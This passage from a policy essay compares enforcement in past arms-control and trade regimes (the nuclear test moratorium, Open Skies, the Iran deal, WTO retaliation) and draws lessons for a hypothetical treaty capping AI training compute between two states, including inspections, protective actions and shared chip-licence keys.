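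The evidence available to outsiders can't settle whether China conducted a nuclear test (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The international monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. It can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far weaker. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. American officials say China muffled the blast in a large underground cavity. In rock, this might reduce a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

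If Washington responded with an open nuclear explosion, it would be committing an obvious breach in response to one it hasn't publicly proved. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reported that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November 2026 that Moscow would take "adequate and proportional" countermeasures if the United States or any other power tested. One disputed event in 2020 could then end everyone's restraint on testing. Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, argues that the accusation alone may help make a return to testing seem normal.

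Matching would also lose the United States more than it gained. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45, so it already has far more data. Experts interviewed in Losey (2025), *Experts*, expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Rusten thinks China would gain the most from renewed testing, though it is very unlikely to go first.

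Other responses would leave the moratorium in place. Rusten suggests putting neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment had set off a chain reaction. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), Washington has proposed that the United States and China visit each other's nuclear sites. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a muffled test. These measures would make another Chinese test harder to hide, though they would not punish China for a test in 2020. After a doubtful reading from one of B's data centres, A could likewise keep to the agreed limits and work on making breaches easier to detect.

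### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 limits secrecy rather than weapons by requiring each member to let the others fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over its territory. Members carried out more than 1,500 flights after the treaty came into force in 2002 and normally settled disagreements in its consultative commission, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

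Members of the Open Skies Treaty couldn't settle a disagreement over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight crossed back and forth over the territory, and Russia complained that it had disrupted the region's only international airport. Russia then restricted flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and insisted that the treaty permitted this, the Arms Control Association reported. The United States disagreed. The treaty already set a maximum of 5,500 kilometres for flights from the airfield in question, according to an American compliance finding reproduced by the blog Vessel of Interest (2016). Russia also kept flights away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia.

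The United States responded with its own limits, due to begin on 1 January 2018. It restricted Russian flights over a missile defence base in Alaska and cut the permitted distance over Hawaii to 900 kilometres, about half of what Russia had flown there in October, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. American officials said they would lift the measures if Russia complied with the treaty, according to RFE/RL (2017). The measures were limited and reversible, and they closely resembled Russia's breach. They also took away something Russia was using, unlike the cancellation of inspectors' visas under New START.

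Russia kept its original restrictions and added new ones. It reduced the number of airbases that American flights could use, starting on the same day, Bloomberg (2017) reported. In 2019 it refused to let a flight pass over a large military exercise. The original restrictions were still in place in January 2020, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020). The United States left the treaty that November, and Russia left in December 2021, after complaining that the remaining members wouldn't guarantee not to share their pictures with the Americans. More than 30 other states are still members.

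The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that matching destroyed the treaty, because the United States decided to leave more than two years after imposing its restrictions. Before it imposed any of them, General Joseph Dunford, the country's senior military officer, had told the Senate that the treaty shouldn't stay in place if Russia wasn't complying, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By late 2019 Washington was also complaining that Russia was using its flights to help it target American infrastructure. The Trump administration had left two other nuclear agreements by then.

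Matching therefore seems to have accompanied the treaty's collapse more than it caused it. A government that wanted to stay could have accepted shorter flights over Kaliningrad and Hawaii. The Deep Cuts Commission's *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) still described the American countermeasures as reversible two months before Washington announced its exit. But the countermeasures had failed to restore compliance, which helped opponents of the treaty argue that only leaving would be enough. The American exit is a more likely cause of the Russian one than matching is, since Moscow's stated reason for leaving followed directly from it.

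In-kind retaliation has another drawback when the breached rule concerns openness, because it reduces openness further. In January 2018 the United States restricted Russian Open Skies flights over Hawaii in response to Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad, but it still couldn't observe Kaliningrad properly afterwards.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits included enriching uranium to no more than 3.67% and keeping no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. Neither Iran nor the United States could easily respond in kind to a breach by the other. The United States hadn't limited its own enrichment, so it could respond to excess Iranian enrichment only in another field. Iran couldn't do much harm with sanctions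 of its own, but it could respond by enriching more uranium.

The United States moved first when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and began to restore American sanctions. He objected that some of the deal's limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran considered the American actions a breach and cited provisions that let it reduce its own commitments if sanctions returned.

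Iran waited a year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade. In May 2019 it gave them 60 days' notice of further steps, and in July it exceeded the 300-kilogram and 3.67% limits. It took new steps about every two months until January 2020, when it stopped observing any limit on its centrifuges. It announced each step, promised to reverse it if sanctions relief returned, and let the inspectors stay.

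Iran's response was unusually easy to understand by Gurantz's standards, but it failed because Washington wanted a different deal and European governments couldn't make their banks and companies defy American sanctions. Iran then went further, starting to enrich uranium to 20% in January 2021 and restricting inspections the next month. In April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%. Talks on restoring the deal broke down in 2022.

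By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to around 90%, though Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. A should note a flaw in the stepwise method, which is that Iran could always have diluted the uranium, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned by making it.

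### Bombing and the loss of inspections

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in during the 12-day war that followed. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Seven years of sanctions had not stopped those plants from operating. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged sites.

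But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, and it hasn't said what happened to the highly enriched uranium. It had also told the IAEA about another enrichment facility, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), and the agency still doesn't know its condition. In November, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran is storing the uranium. The agency can no longer conclude that Iran hasn't diverted any of its declared material.

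Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, after the bombing and weeks before their right to do so expired. The sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage, so the threat had lost most of its force by the time the Europeans carried it out.

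A second American and Israeli attack, on 28 February 2026, began a larger war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. The memorandum soon broke down over the strait, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) recounts, and the dispute, which had started over centrifuges, was now about shipping.

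The International Monetary Fund expects Iran's economy to shrink by 7.6% in 2026, and the war has cost the United States $48.3 billion, according to Al-Sharif's *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's parliament then took up a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build a bomb. If the bill passed, the dispute over the 2015 limits would also have ended this much older commitment.

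Neither government seems close to a settlement. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors wouldn't return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer wanted an agreement, according to National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, Ray Takeyh argues that the 2025 strikes replaced negotiated limits with repeated military action, which can delay Iran's programme but not end it. He thinks Iran may become more determined to work in secret.

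Tying chip sales to an AI cap would create a similar exchange. If A then stopped the sales over Taiwan or trade, B's natural response would be to exceed the cap. Like Iran, it could do so in steps, going to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then 4 × 10^26, and offering each time to stop if A resumed sales. This would leave A responsible for breaking the bargain and B with the larger models.

### What the three cases can support

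| Limit | Breach | Answer | Reply | The limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Soviet Union resumed testing | United States tested too, at first only underground | Soviet tests continued, and talks resumed | Ended, but a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
| Open Skies, 2014–2021 | Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad | United States restricted flights over Hawaii and Alaska | Russia closed some airbases to American flights | Both left, while other members stayed |
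| Iran deal, 2018–2021 | United States restored sanctions | Iran exceeded its limits in steps | United States kept the sanctions | Iran stopped observing the main limits |
| Iran deal, 2021–2026 | Iran enriched uranium to 60% | Air strikes, then UN sanctions | Iran shut out inspectors and later closed the strait | Defunct, with the uranium unaccounted for |

Differences in power explain the outcomes in the table at least as well as the idea that matching ends better than sanctions and force. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but bombing the Soviet Union would have carried a risk that no American president would have accepted. If Kennedy had answered the 1961 Soviet tests with sanctions, a treaty might still have followed, because the fear of fallout would have been the same.

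These cases are also famous partly because the limits collapsed. Most Open Skies disputes ended in commission meetings that few people remember. In January 1965 a Soviet underground test sent radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, which the 1963 treaty forbids. The United States asked for an explanation, and the treaty survived. Even if the three cases were a random sample, and half of all limits survived a breach, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three limits failed.

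The table also depends on which acts count as breaches. If the French explosion of 1960 released Moscow from its pledge, the Soviet tests weren't a breach. If the United States was entitled to leave the Iran deal in 2018, the first breach was Iran's in 2019, and the American sanctions belong in the column for answers.

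## Rules that fix in advance which answer comes first

After 2018, Iran and the United States each decided for itself who had broken the nuclear deal and how to respond. A treaty can settle part of this in advance by naming a judge, ranking the permitted responses and stating when they must end. World trade law has ranked responses since 1995, putting retaliation in the same field as the breach first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement also ranks responses, but does not include racing to develop AI among them.

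### The order in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. Under its dispute rules (reproduced in EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database), a panel must decide whether a member has broken one of these agreements, and other members can't decide this for themselves. If the panel finds a breach, the offender gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the complainant may ask to retaliate by suspending promises it has made to the offender. The request is granted unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to reject it, so the offender can't block it alone.

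Under Article 22.3, the complainant should first suspend promises in the sector where the breach took place. If that isn't "practicable or effective", it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. If that wouldn't work either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend promises under a different agreement, which is known as cross-retaliation. For instance, it might withdraw copyright protection in reply to an unlawful tariff. If the offender objects, an arbitrator checks whether the complainant followed this order and whether the amount of retaliation equals the harm, but may not question which products or rights the complainant chose.

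All goods count as one sector, so a country that has lost beef sales can put tariffs on motorcycles and still be retaliating in the same sector. A and B's treaty would also have to define its sectors. If it treated model training and chip sales as separate sectors, A would have to exceed the cap before it could cut off B's chips. If it put training and AI hardware in the same sector, A could cut off the chips first.

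Taken literally, the WTO's order would require A to match B's run of 10^27 FLOP before trying anything else. A could still avoid this by using the exceptions. If it had only 50,000 chips, it could argue that matching was impracticable, and if it feared a race, it could argue that matching was ineffective because it would add to the danger the cap was meant to reduce. Even so, the order suits trade better than AI, because a retaliatory tariff is much easier to undo than a model trained in retaliation.

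### A breach that costs nothing

If every stage took the longest time the rules normally allow, about two and a half years would pass between the creation of a panel and the first retaliation. B could complete three more runs of 10^27 FLOP in that time.

WTO remedies also aim only to end a breach, not to make up for past harm, as Vidigal (2022) explains in *Remedies and Compliance*. The offender pays nothing for the years before the ruling, and retaliation must stop when the offender complies.

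With the payoffs used earlier, such a rule would never deter B. B's breach lowers A's payoff from 3 to 0, so an equivalent trade measure would lower B's payoff by 3 in each period. B would then get 2 by staying above the cap and 3 by complying, so it would do better to comply. But it would already have received 5 in the period before A could respond. However patient B is, it therefore gains 2 compared with never breaching, and it could later do the same again. If the measure continued for one period after B complied, it would deter B at any δ of at least 0.67. A and B would need a clause providing for this extra period, which the WTO's rules don't allow.

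They would also struggle to apply the WTO's test of equivalence. Bown and Reynolds (2017) argue in *Trade Agreements and Enforcement* that arbitrators have set the sums to cancel the price advantage the offender gained at the complainant's expense. Economists can estimate that advantage from trade figures, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm a forbidden model does to a rival, especially before its owner has used it.

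### Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil

Arbitrators have allowed three complainants to retaliate under another agreement, although Brazil could do so only for retaliation above a certain amount. Vidigal's list of awards gives the sums.

| Complainant and dispute | Award | Allowed each year | Used? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the EU over bananas | 2000 | $201.6 million | Unclear | The EU changed its policy |
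| Antigua against the United States over gambling services | 2007 | $21 million | No | The United States changed nothing |
| Brazil against the United States over cotton subsidies | 2009 | About $295 million | No | A settlement short of compliance |

Vidigal records that retaliation took place in the bananas dispute, but he counts Ecuador together with the United States, which had won its own award of $191.4 million in 1999. American retaliation alone could explain the European change of policy. The clearest failure is Antigua's case. Antigua had a ruling in its favour and permission to retaliate, but $21 million a year is trivial to the United States.

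Suspending intellectual property rights appeals to small countries because it can save them money, while a tariff raises prices for their own consumers. Vidigal finds that attempts to do this have had little success. He also thinks that a punishment fails in its purpose if it does the punisher no harm, since a state shows how seriously it takes a breach by accepting harm to itself. Barrett's work on treaties suggests the opposite, because a state is more likely to carry out a threat that would do it little harm. Both can be right, because accepting harm shows resolve after a breach, but the prospect of that harm makes the threat harder to believe beforehand.

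Few disputes get as far as retaliation. By the end of 2019, WTO members had formally requested consultations, the first step in a dispute, 535 times, and only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over retaliation. Vidigal takes this as a sign that over 90% of disputes ended satisfactorily. That seems generous, because a country in Antigua's position might drop a complaint once it saw it couldn't hurt the offender. Of the 16 disputes in which members had won the right to retaliate by June 2022, his table lists only six as leading to retaliation.

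He concludes that retaliation works best as a threat. Among the disputes that reached an award, the offender changed its conduct in three before any retaliation and in three only afterwards, so the awards alone don't show whether he is right. But his explanation is plausible, and it resembles Drezner's point about sanctions: an offender that hasn't given in to the threat has usually decided to accept the consequences.

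### Whether the power to retaliate matters

A legal right to retaliate is worth more to a country that buys a lot from the offender. Bown (2004), in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, studied 174 disputes between 1973 and 1998 under the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT. He measured how much the defendant's imports of the disputed goods from the complainant grew between the year before the dispute and three years after it. For each extra percentage point of the defendant's exports that went to the complainant, those imports grew by 2% to 3% more. The pattern also held for complainants other than the United States.

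Bown found only weak evidence that rulings mattered by themselves. In his simplest model, a guilty verdict helped complainants other than the four largest traders, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for the kind of trade barrier in dispute. On average, imports of the disputed goods hardly grew, while the defendant's other imports from the complainant typically rose by about a third.

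Import growth is an imperfect measure of compliance, because a government might comply just as demand for the product fell, or remain in breach while trade grew for another reason. Bown accounts for some of this by including the defendant's economic growth and the complainant's sales to other countries. The working-paper version of *Trade Agreements and Enforcement*, which covers disputes from 1995 to 2009, also attributes some of the differences in outcomes to the capacity to retaliate.

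*Developing Countries as Plaintiffs and Defendants in GATT/WTO Trade Disputes* (Bown 2004) found a similar pattern in 64 disputes brought by developing countries. Where imports grew, the complainant had been buying an average of $8.6 billion of the defendant's exports, compared with $4.1 billion where they didn't. In this smaller sample, guilty verdicts were in fact associated with larger trade gains. Developing countries also did better under the WTO than before it. Bown suggests that they may have learned to bring cases against countries they could threaten, in which case the new rules deserve less of the credit.

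If governments behaved the same way under an AI agreement, breaches by the states that are hardest to hurt might go unchallenged. A treaty right to retaliate in trade would give state A a serious threat against state B if A bought 15% of B's exports, but not if A bought 2%. Even a large share might not make B comply, because a government will give up a tariff on bananas more readily than a military advantage.

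### Proportionality in general international law

Where a treaty has no enforcement rules, general international law applies. It distinguishes retortions, which are unfriendly but lawful acts, from countermeasures, which would be breaches if they weren't responses to another state's breach. The American measures under New START were countermeasures. If A never promised to sell B chips, it can stop selling them without a legal excuse. But if a trade agreement obliges A to sell them, or if A exceeds the cap itself, A has to justify its conduct as a countermeasure.

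The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on countermeasures in 2001. Under its commentary, the wronged state may suspend a different obligation from the one the other side broke, but a countermeasure is more likely to be necessary and proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one. The commentary gives the example of a dispute between France and the United States over air routes, in which the American response also concerned air routes.

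On this view, A could quite easily defend a single run of 10^27 FLOP, because it would be the same size as B's. To defend a tariff that broke a trade agreement, A would have to show how many dollars of trade a forbidden model was worth. But the commission's comment is about what a state may lawfully do. A proportionate training run can still make a catastrophe more likely, so a lawyer and a safety researcher could give A's government opposite advice.

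The commission also excludes force from countermeasures. If A bombed B's data centre, A would have to claim self-defence, even though B had only trained a model.

### The order in the AI drafts

Scher and colleagues make that claim in advance. Their draft describes superintelligence as a threat to every party and cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. They also try to put several steps before any use of force.

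Under Article XI, a state that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The procedure draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complainant can ask the agreement's Executive Council for an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. A council that finds a breach can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions are measures to stop dangerous AI development directly, such as cyber sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes.

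This is far quicker than the WTO's process. If A complained on day 100 of B's run and the council agreed at once, inspectors could be on site by about day 107, with six months of training still to go. Giving up hardware would also suit this breach well. If B surrendered 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, it would need about eight years to repeat the run, and A would not have trained anything itself.

Nothing on the list lets A resume its own development above the cap. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a second violator would only make things worse. But ruling out racing removes a deterrent. With the earlier payoffs, the threat to race deters B if δ is at least 0.5, while a threat only to end trade requires a δ of at least 0.75. The draft relies on the threat of force to supply the missing deterrence.

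A couldn't lawfully leave the agreement to race either. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Few governments angry enough to leave would comply. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties didn't stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke warns that a treaty that leaves governments too little freedom makes violations more likely. If B had to give up its chips to leave openly, it might stay in and cheat. Finke's alternative of four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

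### Who can block a finding

The council decides by consensus, so if either of its first two members, the United States and China, were accused, that country could refuse an inspection and presumably also block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the articles from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the council 15 members and let a majority decide. That would remove the veto, but the United States and China might not join an agreement that let other countries vote to take away their chips. The WTO's rules also formally remove the veto, but its appeals body stopped working in late 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

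The veto in the newer draft mainly blocks the milder responses. If B blocked the council, A couldn't get extra monitoring or an order to surrender hardware. But A could still impose its own sanctions, and Article XII would let it take protective actions on "credible evidence" without waiting for a vote. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt at superintelligence. If A and B adopted this wording, even a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would meet that part of the test, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect B from attack.

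The draft makes force a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But it waives these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Any training run that will finish in six months is arguably time-sensitive, since sanctions may take longer than that to work.

The rules for ending an attack are better. A would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, state the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop when B met them. It would have to stop if the coalition certified that the forbidden activity had ended, or if B verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips involved. These duties would achieve much of what Gurantz thinks words alone can't, because B would have agreed in advance on what such a statement meant. However, A would have a veto over the certificate if the council had to approve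 it. The council must also review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, and A could block a finding against itself, just as B could.

### A promise not to hit back

B's obligation under the draft is more unusual. Parties promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If governments kept this promise, A could stop a forbidden run without starting a war.

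B could easily get out of the promise, which covers only actions that meet the draft's requirements, by saying that A's evidence was weak or its strike excessive. As Vidigal observes of trade disputes, a state that denies the original breach will see the punishment as the first offence and respond to that. B would also be deciding whether to keep this promise just after breaking the treaty's main one, and possibly after the strike had killed some of its citizens.

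States do sometimes accept authorised punishment. In October 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against the EU over aircraft subsidies, up to about $7.5 billion a year. The EU retaliated only after winning an award of about $4 billion in its own case a year later. Brazil and Canada each won the right to retaliate over the other's aircraft subsidies, but tacitly agreed not to use it. But these governments had an outside judge, expected to be allowed to retaliate in turn, and faced no military attack. B would have no outside judge and little reason to wait.

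The promise could also be dangerous if A believed it. In the earlier example, A would lose 100 in a war and should attack if the chance that attacking leads to war is below 15%. Suppose that chance is 20% without the promise and 10% with it. A then attacks only if the promise is in place, which raises the chance of war after B's breach from zero to 10%. B might foresee the attack and not breach, as Scher and colleagues hope. The promise makes the world safer only if it prevents enough breaches to outweigh the extra attacks.

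### Holding the keys to each other's chips

The shared keys that Finke mentions could be digital licences. Chips would work only with a current licence, and every licence would need signatures from both A and B. If A discovered B's run on day 100, it could give a cross-domain answer by refusing to sign the next licence.

Shorter licences would stop B's chips sooner. With 30-day licences, the chips might run until day 130 and complete about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With weekly licences, they would stop by day 107, at about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Both totals are above the cap but well below 10^27. However, a technical fault could more easily shut down lawful work if licences were shorter.

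Withholding a key has two advantages over the other answers. First, if the alarm was false, A can sign again, and B's engineers can resume from their last saved copy of the model. Second, if B replies by withholding A's licences, both states end up training less, whereas each step in a race leaves them training more. B's reply could still do serious damage, since it might also stop chips that serve hospitals and banks. The two states could limit the damage by licensing each data centre separately, so that A could stop only the one with the forbidden run.

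B would physically hold its chips and could spend years looking for a way around the lock. It might also keep older chips without locks or make new ones in secret. Enough of these would let it finish a forbidden run anyway, so A would still need inspectors. A also couldn't use a key to erase a finished model, although it could limit how many licensed chips B used to run the model. Anyone who stole or destroyed the signing keys could disrupt AI in both countries at once.

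A could also misuse its key. During a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, it could stop B's data centres even though B had kept to the cap, and B would know this before agreeing to the system. More signatories would increase the danger. Finke imagines an agreement among China and NATO's 32 members. If all 33 states had to sign every licence, and each had a 1% chance per year of refusing for an unrelated reason, the chance of at least one such refusal would be about 28% a year. Requiring fewer signatures would reduce that risk, but it might let a group of allies keep a violator's chips running.
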